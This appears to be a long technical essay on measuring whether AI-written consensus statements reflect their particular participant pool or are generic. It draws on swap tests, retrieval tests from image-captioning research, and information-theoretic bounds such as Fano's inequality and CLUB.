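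This matters for the comparison because the 20 statements were already compromises. In a real deliberation, people write what they think, sometimes bluntly. Twenty attempts at a compromise give a model much less information about a pool than 20 opinions would. Chooi and colleagues also told the version that read the statements, but not the blind version, to write something different from all of them, which may have steered it away from the best compromise available.

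The versions that received rankings or voter descriptions beat the blind statement on all six topics, so information about the voters could improve the score. But it did not always help. When a GPT model only had to choose one of the 20 existing statements, giving it the rankings worsened its average on the Electoral College from 0.0048 to 0.0365.

### A pool the model did not expect

The blind statement may have done well because the critical epsilon measures only how hard a statement is to block, so hearing the participants doesn't improve the score. Or hearing them may improve the score, but the model could already predict roughly what a mixed population of Americans would accept. Changing the pool helps to decide between these explanations, because a statement based on a guess about the general population should score badly when the pool is unusual.

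Chooi and colleagues suspected as much, because developers train language models to suit the general public. They searched the 815 adult personas for ideological keywords, which gave them 431 progressives and 255 conservatives, and repeated the experiment with each group. The results for the blind statement, with some of the conservative results for comparison, were as follows:

| Topic | Blind, mixed | Blind, progressive | Blind, conservative | Conservative, after 20 statements | Conservative, with voter descriptions |
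|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 | 0.2313 | 0.1065 |
| Electoral College | 0.0093 | 0.0280 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0088 |
| Healthcare | 0.0080 | 0.0113 | 0.0050 | 0.0178 | 0.0048 |
| Policing | 0.0045 | 0.0048 | 0.0225 | 0.0393 | 0.0033 |
| Environment | 0.0085 | 0.0035 | 0.0843 | 0.0230 | 0.0065 |
| Trust in elections | 0.0200 | 0.0215 | 0.0220 | 0.0305 | 0.0010 |

On abortion, the blind score for conservative voters was 0.2775, about 27 times the score for the mixed population. A score that high could mean, for example, that 64% of the voters preferred the same 64% of the alternatives. A random existing statement scored 0.1751, so it would have suited the conservatives better.

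That last figure needs some caution, because the random baselines for conservative and progressive voters are identical on every topic. Two different populations are unlikely to produce the same six averages, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The conclusion still holds, because Chooi and colleagues also inserted a random statement from outside the 100 into the conservatives' rankings, and it scored 0.1360.

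With descriptions of the voters, the score on abortion fell to 0.1065, which is still poor but shows that knowing the pool can improve the score. It does so when the model's default guess is wrong. For the mixed population, the guess was evidently close enough. The guess also seems to have been closer to what the progressives would accept, since the blind score on abortion rose only to 0.0185 for them. Progressives make up just over half of the personas, so the mixed population already leaned their way.

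By contrast, the blind score for all three populations was between 0.0050 and 0.0113 on healthcare and between 0.0200 and 0.0220 on trust in elections. The model wrote these statements without hearing any participants, and three rather different pools found them about equally acceptable. The healthcare statements, at least, are close to pool-generic, and the critical epsilon does not penalise them for it.

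So both explanations are partly right, depending on the topic. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. The question on policing asks how to address bias and the use of force "while maintaining public safety", so a model can produce a decent compromise by turning the question into a sentence. The question on abortion asks only what should guide the laws. Wording doesn't explain everything, though, because the environmental question asks for a balance between protection and growth, and the blind statement still did badly with conservatives (0.0843).

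Reading the voter descriptions also probably doesn't count as hearing from the participants. Each description gave the voter's age, sex, race, education, occupation, political views and religion. These details can identify a group as Catholic Republicans, but they don't show what any of them thinks about abortion law. Reading 20 statements by conservatives improved the score a lot on the environment and modestly on abortion, but left it unchanged or made it worse on the other four topics. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing who the participants are helps than that hearing from them does.

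Even that may not carry over to real people. GPT models both wrote the statements from descriptions of the voters and ranked them while playing those same voters. If both steps rely on the same stereotype of a conservative, the descriptions will improve the score whether or not the stereotype is accurate. The personas could also have little effect on the rankings. When Chooi and colleagues asked the model to rank all 100 statements at once, it often produced nearly the same ranking for very different voters, so they switched to having it pick the best and worst in batches. After that, 98 of 100 test rankings were unique, though this doesn't show that they were realistic.

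All the statements also came from one family of models, and another family might have different defaults. The scores measure only acceptability, and Chooi and colleagues did not report how similar the blind statements were to the informed ones. On policing, the two kinds of statement could have been almost identical or completely different and still have received the same scores. To find out whether the input changed what the model wrote, a researcher would need to compare the texts, with repeated runs as a baseline.

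### Participants whose opinions the model never saw

Research with real people on this question began with the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Bakker and colleagues had found that participants agreed more with its statements than with those of simpler systems, but they realised that it might simply be writing statements that people like in general, without tailoring them to the group. To check, they left some members of the group out of the input without telling those members.

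The participants were British residents in groups of five, who each wrote an opinion on a political question such as whether to lower the speed limit. For some statements, the model received only three or four of the five opinions. All five members then rated every statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. For each statement, Bakker and colleagues took the median agreement among the members whose opinions the model had received and subtracted the median among the others.

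The average gap in agreement was 0.47 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The average gap in quality ratings was 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.25), so it could easily be zero. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.0036). People who had been left out agreed less with the statement but thought it about as well written, which suggests they objected to its content. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the particular opinions it received.

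This design is useful because the included and excluded participants rate the same statement. If the statement appeals equally to everyone, both groups rate it highly and the gap is zero. A platitude such as A would therefore fail the test, however much the group liked it. The ratings also come from people with a stake in whether the statement reflects their view, and the design needs no fit score.

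A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale is not large, but a larger one was hard to get in this test. In about half of the rounds, all the members started on the same side of the question. When the others have said much the same thing, leaving one member out removes little from the input, and the excluded member will probably agree with the statement anyway. Replacing the whole pool with people who think differently should produce a larger gap.

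However, the model could produce this gap by picking up only which side people are on. Suppose four members oppose lowering the voting age and the fifth supports it. If the model reads only the four opponents' views, it will write a statement against the change, and the fifth member will disagree with it. Any four opponents in the country might have received the same statement, so the gap doesn't show that the model picked up anything else about these four. B could pass this test too, since a commuter who rejects any charge at all would dislike it if the model had written it after reading only the others' views.

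Bakker and colleagues collected the data for a stricter comparison. Before writing their opinions, participants rated how far they agreed with a one-sentence position such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." One could compare only included and excluded members who gave similar answers. Any gap that remained would have to come from people's reasons, conditions and exceptions, which distinguish C from B.

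Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, found that participants preferred the Habermas Machine's revised statements to its initial ones about two-thirds of the time. But people might prefer a revision merely because it comes later and they have put work into their critiques. A later experiment tested this by withholding the critiques from one version of the system. In 50 groups, 245 new participants wrote critiques and then ranked statements from this version and from one that had read the critiques. They ranked the statements informed by the critiques higher, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for length.

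The version without critiques was only partly blind, because the system still had the participants' original opinions. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the critiques added something, but it is less clear that they added something specific to the group. Critics of a draft often ask for clearer wording or some recognition of the other side, which might improve the statement for any group. Giving the system another group's critiques on the same question would separate the two effects. If the participants liked that revision just as much, the benefit came from having critiques, whoever wrote them.

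### Predicting the statement from the opinions

The same paper contains the regression that predicts the winning statement's embedding from the members' opinions. It needs no change to the input and, as Chooi and colleagues describe it, has roughly the form

*e*(*x*) ≈ *w*₁*e*(*o*₁) + *w*₂*e*(*o*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*e*(*o*ₙ),

where *e*(*x*) is the embedding of the winning statement, *e*(*o*ᵢ) is the embedding of member *i*'s opinion, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that opinion. The analysis separates a majority from a minority according to whether members had initially agreed or disagreed with the proposal. Tessler and colleagues concluded that successful statements "incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority position".

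Positive weights for the minority still do not show that the statement depends on these particular people. Opinions on lowering the voting age mention 16-year-olds, maturity and elections, and so do statements on the subject. A blind statement that acknowledged both sides would resemble the opinions on both sides, and the regression would give positive weights to people whose opinions the model had never seen.

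Adding strangers' opinions to the regression would make it a test of pool-genericness. For each group, the regression would include the opinions of a second group on the same question, with a similar split between supporters and opponents, and estimate all the weights together. If the statement is specific to its group, the members' opinions should receive clearly larger weights than the strangers'. If the weights are about the same, the statement reflects what people on each side of the issue usually write, and it could have been written for any other group with the same split.

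## Retrieval tests: finding the deliberation a statement came from

In a retrieval test, a program or a person reads a statement and tries to pick the deliberation it came from out of several candidates. The comparisons are the same as in a swap test, but only the ranking of the candidates matters, not the size of the gaps between them. This avoids having to interpret small drops like the ones in *TreeReview*.

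### How to run the test

For each statement, the tester assembles *N* candidate deliberations: the true source and *N* − 1 wrong ones, called *distractors*. A *retriever*, either a program or a human reader, ranks them by how well they fit the statement. The usual measure is R@*k*, the share of statements whose true source is among the *k* best-ranked candidates. Random ranking would give an R@*k* of *k*/*N* and a mean rank of (*N* + 1)/2. With 20 candidates, R@1 would be 5%, R@5 would be 25% and the mean rank would be 10.5.

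It helps to report more than one of these figures. R@1 doesn't change when the source moves from twelfth place to third, and a few statements with very poor ranks can distort the mean rank. R@1 also has the advantage of converting into bits.

Most automatic retrievers compare embeddings. They take the list of numbers for the statement, *u*, and the one for the deliberation, *v*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

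cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their directions matter. For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings often have a thousand or more entries. Since a deliberation contains many opinions, the retriever can embed each one separately and average the cosines. A language model can also read the statement and the candidates and rank them directly. This is slower, but the ranking is more likely to reflect a word like "not".

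Some deliberations will rank highly regardless of the statement. If the commuters wrote long opinions that cover many topics, their deliberation may be fairly close to every statement, and the retriever will retrieve it even when the statement is generic. The tester can reduce this problem by using the same number of opinions for every candidate deliberation, and check for it by counting how often each deliberation ranks first for statements from other deliberations.

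### How the distractors decide what the test measures

Suppose a researcher has many statements like each of A, B and C from the congestion-charge example, and always offers five candidates. A calls for fair and regularly reviewed policy, B would spare people with no alternative to driving, and C is the detailed plan with the number 14 bus. An ideal retriever would have roughly this R@1:

| Type of statement | Four distractors on other issues | Four distractors on the same issue |
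|---|---|---|
| Like A | 20% | 20% |
| Like B | 100% | 20% |
| Like C | 100% | 100% |

With five candidates, a random guess is right 20% of the time. Statement A fits every candidate, so the retriever can only guess. Statement B is easy to place when the distractors are about compulsory voting and other issues, because only one candidate is about driving. When all five pools discussed the congestion charge, B fits them all and accuracy falls to 20%. Distractors on other issues therefore test whether a statement is issue-generic, and distractors on the same issue test whether it is pool-generic.

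A large random set of distractors can make B look excellent. Suppose the candidates are all 300 deliberations in the collection of 100 issues with three pools each. B fits the three pools that discussed the charge equally well and the others hardly at all. Its source comes first a third of the time, which is 100 times the chance rate. R@3 is 100%, and the mean rank is 2, compared with 150.5 by chance. A reader who saw only these figures would probably not realise that B could have come from any of those three pools.

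An R@1 therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many distractors there were and how they were chosen. Most research on this method comes from image captioning. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (Kang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) used human-written captions from two standard collections to search for the photographs they described. The right photograph came first for 34.6% of captions from MSCOCO and 63.1% from Flickr30k. Flickr30k's usual test set has 1,000 photographs and MSCOCO's has 5,000, so the higher score doesn't show that people wrote more distinctive captions for Flickr30k.

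The similarity of the distractors matters as well as their number. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Contrastive Rewards*, object that earlier researchers had chosen distractors that showed the same kind of scene but few of the same objects. If the target photograph shows a bathroom with a towel and the other bathrooms have none, "a bathroom with a towel" is enough to identify it. They built harder sets by using an embedding model to find photographs of similar scenes, then ranking those photographs by how many objects and attributes, such as colours, each shared with the target. In these sets, a caption has to mention the pink towel and the blue shower curtain to identify the target.

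For consensus statements, the equivalent is a pool of distractor groups that discussed the same parts of the issue. The residents are a good distractor group because they also wanted exemptions, but for different people.

### From a test of captions to a reward

Dai and Lin (2017), in *Contrastive Learning for Image Captioning*, ran an early version of the test, which they called self-retrieval. They had three captioning models each describe 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO. For each caption, they calculated how likely the same model was to write it for each of the 5,000 photographs, and ranked the photographs by that probability. The table shows the percentage of captions for which the photograph it described ranked in the top 1, 5, 50 or 500.

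| Model | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 50 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuraltalk2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 3.02 | 27.50 |
| AdaptiveAttention | 0.10 | 0.96 | 11.76 | 78.46 |
| AdaptiveAttention, contrastive training | 0.32 | 1.18 | 11.84 | 80.96 |
| Chance | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

With Neuraltalk2's captions, the right photograph ranked first exactly as often as it would by chance. With AdaptiveAttention's captions, it usually ranked in the top tenth but came first for only five photographs in 5,000. By this measure, AdaptiveAttention's captions conveyed the kind of scene but rarely the specific photograph, much as B conveys the issue but not the pool.

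Contrastive training also uses photographs with the wrong captions. The model is trained to give the right captions a higher probability than a fixed reference model does, and the wrong ones a lower probability. This raised the number of photographs ranked first from five to 16 but hardly changed the number in the top 50. One possible reason is that Dai and Lin picked the wrong captions at random, which, as Mao and colleagues point out, makes them easy for a model to reject.

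Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, turned the test into a training reward. Their system writes a caption, and a retrieval module compares it with the photograph it describes and with the other photographs in the same training batch. The penalty is

max over *j* ≠ *i* of [*m* − *s*(*c*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) + *s*(*c*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)],

or zero if that is negative. Here *s*(*c*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) is the similarity between the caption and its own photograph, *s*(*c*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) is its similarity to a distractor, and *m* is a margin. If the margin is 0.2, the right photograph scores 0.7 and the closest distractor scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the distractor's score falls to 0.5.

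The system's reward was its CIDEr score minus this penalty. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles human captions of the same photograph, and gives rare phrases more weight. R@1 rose from 27.5% with CIDEr alone to 33.0% with the combined reward, and R@10 rose from 74.0% to 80.1%. But Liu and colleagues measured these gains with the same retrieval module that had supplied the reward, so the captions may partly have adapted to it. The improved system also trained on extra photographs without captions. The share of captions the system used only once rose from 61.6% to 72.3%, which is better evidence because counting repeats doesn't require a retriever.

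The choice of distractors affected training too. Liu and colleagues ranked the extra photographs by how well they matched a human caption and drew distractors from different parts of the list. Distractors ranked 100 to 1,000 gave a CIDEr score of 117.1, compared with 114.1 for the top 100 and 114.6 without any such selection. The top matches often fitted the caption about as well as the right photograph did, so the system lost reward for captions that had nothing wrong with them. The same would happen with two pools of commuters who want the same things, because a statement that fits both may correctly report what each pool thinks.

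A developer could give the Habermas Machine a similar reward by adding a retrieval term to predicted approval. But as with random swaps, a random batch would give statements like B the full reward, so the batch would need to include several pools that discussed the same issue. The weight of the retrieval term also matters. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled the penalty's weight, CIDEr fell from 117.1 to 113.7.

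### CIDErBtw, a measure that compares captions with captions

Running a retriever during training takes time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Compare and Reweight*, proposed a cheaper measure called CIDErBtw, short for "between-set CIDEr". For each photograph, they find the five most similar ones, each of which has five human captions. The score is the average CIDEr between the generated caption and these 25 captions:

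CIDErBtw(*c*) = (1/*KN*) Σₖ Σₙ CIDEr(*c*, *c*ₙᵏ),

where *K* is the number of similar photographs, *N* is the number of human captions for each, and *c*ₙᵏ is the *n*th caption of the *k*th photograph. A lower score is better, because it means the caption has less in common with descriptions of similar scenes.

In one example, a captioning model wrote "A living room with a couch and a table" for two different living rooms, and the caption scored 141.5 and 174.2. The human captions of these rooms scored between 31.2 and 73.0, and the lowest-scoring was "A large tan living room bathed in sunlight."

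Wang and colleagues still used a retriever to find the similar photographs for CIDErBtw, but after that the measure only compares words. For consensus statements, even the initial search might be unnecessary, since the tester already knows which pools discussed the same issue.

A caption with a low CIDErBtw can still be inaccurate, so Wang and colleagues recommend using CIDErBtw alongside CIDEr. One of their training rewards subtracts a multiple of CIDErBtw from a weighted version of CIDEr. This difference is essentially the drop in score in a swap test with similar distractors.

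CIDErBtw also depends on the comparison set. In *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) varied the number of similar photographs. An ordinary model scored 93.1 with one similar photograph and 74.1 with 15, because each additional photograph was less similar to the target. A model they had trained for distinctiveness did better every time. Its lead grew from 0.9 points with one photograph to 3.0 with 15, though they describe the difference as stable. When they chose the five photographs whose human captions were most similar to the target's, the lead was only 0.2.

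Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest what might happen when a system is optimised for endorsement. They trained four captioning models to imitate human captions, then trained them further with CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr rose for all four, but R@1 fell for three. In the simplest model, CIDEr rose from 97.9 to 104.4 while R@1 fell from 15.4% to 11.4%. In the most recent design, a transformer, R@1 rose from 21.5% to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns to use the words that all five human captions share, much as Gao and colleagues suggested for peer reviews. A system rewarded for approval from a whole group could learn something similar, though approval is a different target from similarity, and the transformer's result shows that R@1 does not always fall.

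### The retrieval game with people

Wang and colleagues also had people act as the retriever. Twenty participants each saw a caption and two similar photographs, and chose the photograph that the caption described better. There were 50 pairs, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Training for distinctiveness raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.9% for one model and from 75.2% to 79.8% for another. These are gains of 5.2 and 4.6 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues report as percentages. The relative gains are about 7.6% and 6.1%.

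Their 2020 paper describes the same game with an earlier version of the training. The text gives the second model's gain as 14.4%, which must be a misprint, because the accuracies in the table are 75.2% and 79.6%, a difference of 4.4 points.

Wang and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but their test treats every answer as independent. The same people judged the same pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. People already chose correctly about 70% to 75% of the time with the ordinary captions, so with only two candidates there was limited room to improve.

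A reader could compare consensus statement C with the opinions of the commuters and the residents, and say which pool it came from. Reading two sets of opinions takes much longer than looking at two photographs, so each reader could judge only a few statements. With one answer for each of 50 statements, at least 32 would have to be right to make guessing an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03).

The participants could also take part in a line-up, in which each commuter tries to pick out their own group's statement from among statements that other groups produced on the same question. This reverses the usual test, because the source stays the same and the statements vary. A line-up would have shown that Forer's personality sketch was generic, because every student had received the same one.

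A line-up of this kind has some complications:

- It has to take place before the participants see their group's statement, because otherwise they may simply remember it.
- If the participants never read one another's opinions, each can recognise only their own contribution. A commuter who wrote about early trains has no way to know that someone else mentioned hospital staff.
- People may pick the statement they like best. Suppose 70% of the commuters choose C over the residents' statement. That looks like recognition, but if 65% of the residents also choose C as their own, most of the commuters' success comes from C's general appeal.

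To deal with the last problem, the tester should show both pools the same line-up and compare how often each picks a given statement. In this example, the rates differ by only five percentage points.

No published experiment seems to have run a line-up with consensus statements. Bakker and colleagues came closest when they compared members whose opinions the model had received with members whose opinions it had not, but those participants rated each statement separately and did not have to tell their own group's statement from another's.

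### Different retrievers give different scores

R@*k* depends heavily on the retriever. Dai and Lin's contrastive method had an R@1 of 0.32% and an R@5 of 1.18% when they ranked photographs by the captioning model's own probabilities. Wang and colleagues report 24.1% and 52.5% for the same method with VSE++, a model trained to match photographs with text. The two tests may have used somewhat different photographs, but that could hardly explain a 75-fold difference in R@1. Dai and Lin's low figures therefore probably reflect their retriever more than the captions.

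This makes it risky to compare scores across papers. Another captioning system in Wang and colleagues' comparison had an R@1 of 45.3%, far above the others, but its developers used their own retrieval model. Wang and colleagues mark the figure as not directly comparable.

Even with a single retriever, R@*k* is better for comparing systems than for judging individual texts. When Wang and colleagues compared four captioning systems, people's accuracy in the retrieval game ranged from 72.6% to 79.6% and was generally higher for systems with higher R@1. But when people judged which caption was more distinctive in each of 600 pairs, their judgements had a correlation of only 0.13 with the VSE++ results and 0.19 with CIDErBtw. A council should not rely on either kind of score alone to decide whether a particular statement is generic.

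A tester can at least check the retriever on the participants' own opinions, as with a fit score. If the retriever matches only 30% of the commuters' and residents' opinions to the correct pool out of five, an R@1 of 30% for their statements is no reason to call the statements generic. Repeating the test with a second retriever would show whether the result depends on the first, which is particularly important if a system was trained on the first retriever's scores.

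### When generated captions beat human ones

Kang and colleagues found that generated captions can do better than human ones. They trained a captioning model on photographs and text from the web, much of which matched badly. CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, scored how well each text matched its photograph, and the captioning model received this score as an extra input during training. When it wrote new captions, they set the input to a high level. These were the results on the two test sets:

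| Captions | MSCOCO, R@1 | MSCOCO, R@10 | Flickr30k, R@1 | Flickr30k, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 34.6% | 69.9% | 63.1% | 92.0% |
| Generated, no correction for bad matches | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.1% | 85.9% |
| Generated, with CLIP's score as an input | 40.0% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 96.2% |

Kang and colleagues suggest that the human captions were accurate but less distinctive because nobody had asked the writers to make the photographs distinguishable. This is plausible, since someone who sees one photograph of a horse has no reason to mention the mountains unless they know the collection contains other photographs of horses.

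But CLIP encoded the photographs for the captioning model, scored the training texts and acted as the retriever in the test. The captioning model may have learned to write in a way that suits CLIP, which would give it an advantage over people without making its captions more informative to a human reader. Running the retrieval game with people as the retrievers could have settled the question, but Kang and colleagues did not do this.

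In either case, R@1 does not measure overall quality. The captions that beat the human ones had a CIDEr score of only 62 on MSCOCO, and further training on human captions from that collection raised it to 129. Part of that increase comes from matching the collection's style more closely, but it still shows that a high R@1 is weak evidence that a caption resembles what people would write.

Consensus statements have the same problem in a more serious form. "Number 14 bus, night shifts, hospital" would lead almost any retriever to the commuters, but it doesn't state anything they agreed on. A statement that repeated one commuter's eccentric demand could have a perfect R@1 even if everyone else in the pool rejected it. The retrieval score therefore needs to appear next to the share of the pool that endorsed the statement. C is a good result only because 90% of the commuters endorsed it and a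 reader could tell it was theirs.

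## Counting what a statement reveals in bits

Picking the right source half the time is more impressive with 100 candidates than with three. Expressing such results in bits, the unit of information theory, makes them comparable. Information theory also provides a way to separate what a statement reveals about its issue from what it reveals about its pool.

### Entropy, mutual information and PMI

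Suppose a reader knows only that a statement came from one of four equally likely deliberations. The *surprisal* of an outcome with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so finding out which deliberation it was would be worth −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions would settle it: was the issue the congestion charge, and were the participants the commuters? *Entropy* is the average surprisal,

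*H*(*D*) = −Σ *p*(*d*) log₂ *p*(*d*),

and it measures how uncertain the reader is about the deliberation *D*. With *N* equally likely deliberations it is log₂ *N*. If one of the four had a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it would be only 1.36 bits, because the reader could already make a good guess.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which reading the statement *S* reduces this uncertainty:

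*I*(*S*; *D*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *S*),

where *H*(*D* | *S*) is the average entropy that remains after reading. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the equivalent for a single statement *s* and a single deliberation *d*:

PMI(*s*; *d*) = log₂ [*p*(*s* | *d*) / *p*(*s*)].

Here *p*(*s* | *d*) is the probability that the system writes *s* for this deliberation, and *p*(*s*) is the same probability averaged over all deliberations. The PMI is 1 bit if the system is twice as likely as average to write *s* for this deliberation, and −1 bit if it is half as likely. As Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, averaging the PMI over real pairs gives the mutual information, which is never negative.

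### The chain rule

A deliberation consists of an issue *Q* and a pool's opinions *O*. The *chain rule* splits the total information accordingly:

*I*(*S*; *Q*, *O*) = *I*(*S*; *Q*) + *I*(*S*; *O* | *Q*).

The first term measures how much the statement reveals about the issue. The second measures how much it reveals about the opinions to someone who already knows the issue, such as the council that commissioned the consultation.

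If the second term is above zero, the opinions must have affected the text somehow. Blind statements can score highly on the first term, but they score exactly zero on the second.

*I*(*S*; *O*) has to be measured with the issue held fixed, because opinions on a congestion charge reveal the issue. Otherwise B, which would spare people with no alternative to driving, would get credit just for being about driving. Xu and colleagues deal with the same problem in peer review by measuring what a review reveals beyond the paper's abstract.

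The table uses the four deliberations from the congestion-charge example and assumes an ideal reader who knows how often the system writes each statement for each of them. It also assumes that the system is equally likely to write a statement for every deliberation the statement fits and never writes it for the others. The last row is the suburban-meeting statement from the first section, which suited the commuters on both issues.

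| Statement | Deliberations still possible | Bits about the issue | Bits about the pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fair and regularly reviewed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: spare people with no alternative | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: the plan with the number 14 bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold the next meeting in the suburbs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A leaves the reader as uncertain as before. B rules out the two deliberations on compulsory voting, so the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1. C leaves only one possibility. B and the suburban-meeting statement have the same total for opposite reasons, so the total alone is a weak indicator of pool-genericness.

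A system's mutual information is the average over all its statements. If half its statements were like A, a quarter like B and a quarter like C, the average would be 0.75 bits, of which only 0.25 would be about the pool.

These figures also depend on the collection. With two equally likely pools per issue, a statement can reveal at most 1 bit about the pool, while with 64 equally likely pools the limit would be 6 bits.

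### What retrieval accuracy guarantees

An ideal reader is rarely available, but an ordinary retriever can still establish a minimum. The tool is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) survey in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Suppose a retriever has named one of *N* equally likely candidates and is wrong with probability *e*. To find the true source, one can first ask whether the guess was right. The answer is worth at most

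*H*₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits. If the guess was wrong, *N* − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(*N* − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed the sum of these two amounts, so

*I*(*S*; *D*) ≥ log₂ *N* − *H*₂(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1).

With 100 candidates and 50% accuracy, this gives

6.64 − 1 − 0.5 × 6.63 ≈ 2.33 bits.

Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to the retriever's guesses. It also holds for the statements because processing a text cannot add information about where it came from (the *data processing inequality*).

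The guarantee holds only if every candidate is equally likely to be the source and the retriever has no other clue to the answer, such as a file name. The accuracy must also be the true long-run rate. If the 50% was measured on only 100 statements, the true rate could plausibly be 40%, which guarantees about 1.7 bits.

The choice of distractors determines whether these bits concern the issue or the pool. The bound applies to the second term of the chain rule if all the candidates discussed the same issue, and to the total if they were a random mixture. In the earlier collection of 300 deliberations, B fits three equally well, so it carries log₂ 300 − log₂ 3 = 6.64 bits, none of them about the pool. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 1.8 bits from B's R@1 of one third.

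Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the bound for approximate answers, which works for R@*k*. Since the source is always among the top three, at most log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty remain, and the bound recovers the full 6.64 bits.

Low accuracy guarantees nothing in the other direction. A retriever that guesses at random yields a bound of zero, however much the statements reveal.

### The contrastive bound

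Fano's inequality uses only whether the retriever was right. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, also use how confident it was. The retriever scores the true source and *N* − 1 distractors, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss *L* is the average surprisal of the true source under these probabilities, and

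*I*(*S*; *D*) ≥ log₂ *N* − *L*.

With the four deliberations as candidates, a good retriever given B would assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two deliberations on the charge. Its loss would be 1 bit, so the bound would be 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If it assigned C's source a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.32 bits and the bound 1.68 bits.

The loss can't be negative, so the bound can't exceed log₂ *N*. With ten candidates the maximum is 3.32 bits, and showing that statements carry 20 bits would take more than a million candidates. The original derivation of the bound relied on an approximation, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave a full proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*.

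The proof requires the distractors to be independent random draws from the same population as the true sources. If the distractors were cooking recipes, the retriever could pick out the deliberation without reading the statement, and the formula would give even A nearly log₂ *N* bits. To measure how many bits a statement reveals about its pool, the tester should draw distractors at random from the pools that discussed the same issue.

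Any score gives a valid bound under these conditions, but some give a tighter bound than others. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the best score is the PMI between the statement and each candidate, plus any amount that is the same for every candidate. Since *p*(*s*) is the same for every candidate, ranking them by *p*(*s* | *d*) gives the same order as ranking them by PMI. Cosine similarity is at best a substitute for PMI.

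Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the contrastive formula is not a valid estimator of mutual information, and they propose a modified version. Their objection matters most to someone who wants to know the number of bits. A tester who only wants to show that a system used the opinions needs just a lower bound clearly above zero.

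Large amounts of information would be hard to certify with any method. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution of the data will almost always be at most 2 ln *n* + 5 *nats* when it is computed from *n* ≥ 50 samples. A nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm and equals about 1.44 bits, so the limit for 100 pairs of statements and deliberations is about 20 bits. This limit matters little in a test for generic statements, because the values of interest are close to zero.

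### What a swap drop guarantees

A swap test can establish a maximum. Let the fit score be log₂ *p*(*s* | *d*), the log-probability that the system would write the statement for that deliberation. The average drop is then the quantity that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *CLUB*, short for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound":

CLUB = mean of log₂ *p*(*s* | *d*) over true pairs − mean of log₂ *p*(*s* | *d*) over random pairs.

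Subtracting the average of log₂ *p*(*s*) from the first mean would give exactly the mutual information. CLUB uses an average of logarithms where mutual information uses the logarithm of an average. The average of logarithms is never the larger of the two, so CLUB subtracts too little and overstates the information unless the statements are independent of the deliberations.

Suppose the two pools are equally likely, and a system writes C for the commuters 80% of the time and for the residents 20% of the time. Otherwise it writes a plan that exempts disabled drivers. The mean log-probability is −0.72 for true pairs and −1.32 for random ones. CLUB is the drop between them, 0.60 bits, whereas the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Random pairs here include a statement's own pool half the time. Leaving those pairs out doubles the drop to 1.20 bits, which is a looser upper bound. If the system never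 wrote C for the residents, the drop would be infinite, even though a statement can reveal at most 1 bit about which of two equally likely pools it came from.

A small drop in log-probability shows that the statements reveal little, but a large drop doesn't show how much they reveal. In a retrieval test, by contrast, high accuracy is evidence that the system used its input, while low accuracy is inconclusive.

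The guarantee holds only if *p*(*s* | *d*) is exact. Someone who runs the language model can read off the probability of a statement it wrote in one go. This isn't enough for the Habermas Machine, because the generative model's probability leaves out the simulated election.

The bound can fail if the probabilities come from another model. For example, a model whose probabilities didn't depend on the deliberation would show no drop, even for statements like C. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the substitute model's joint distribution of statements and deliberations is at least as close to the true distribution as to one in which statements and deliberations are independent. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When this condition fails, the error is still smaller than ε if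 the substitute's conditional probabilities are within ε of the true ones by the same measure.

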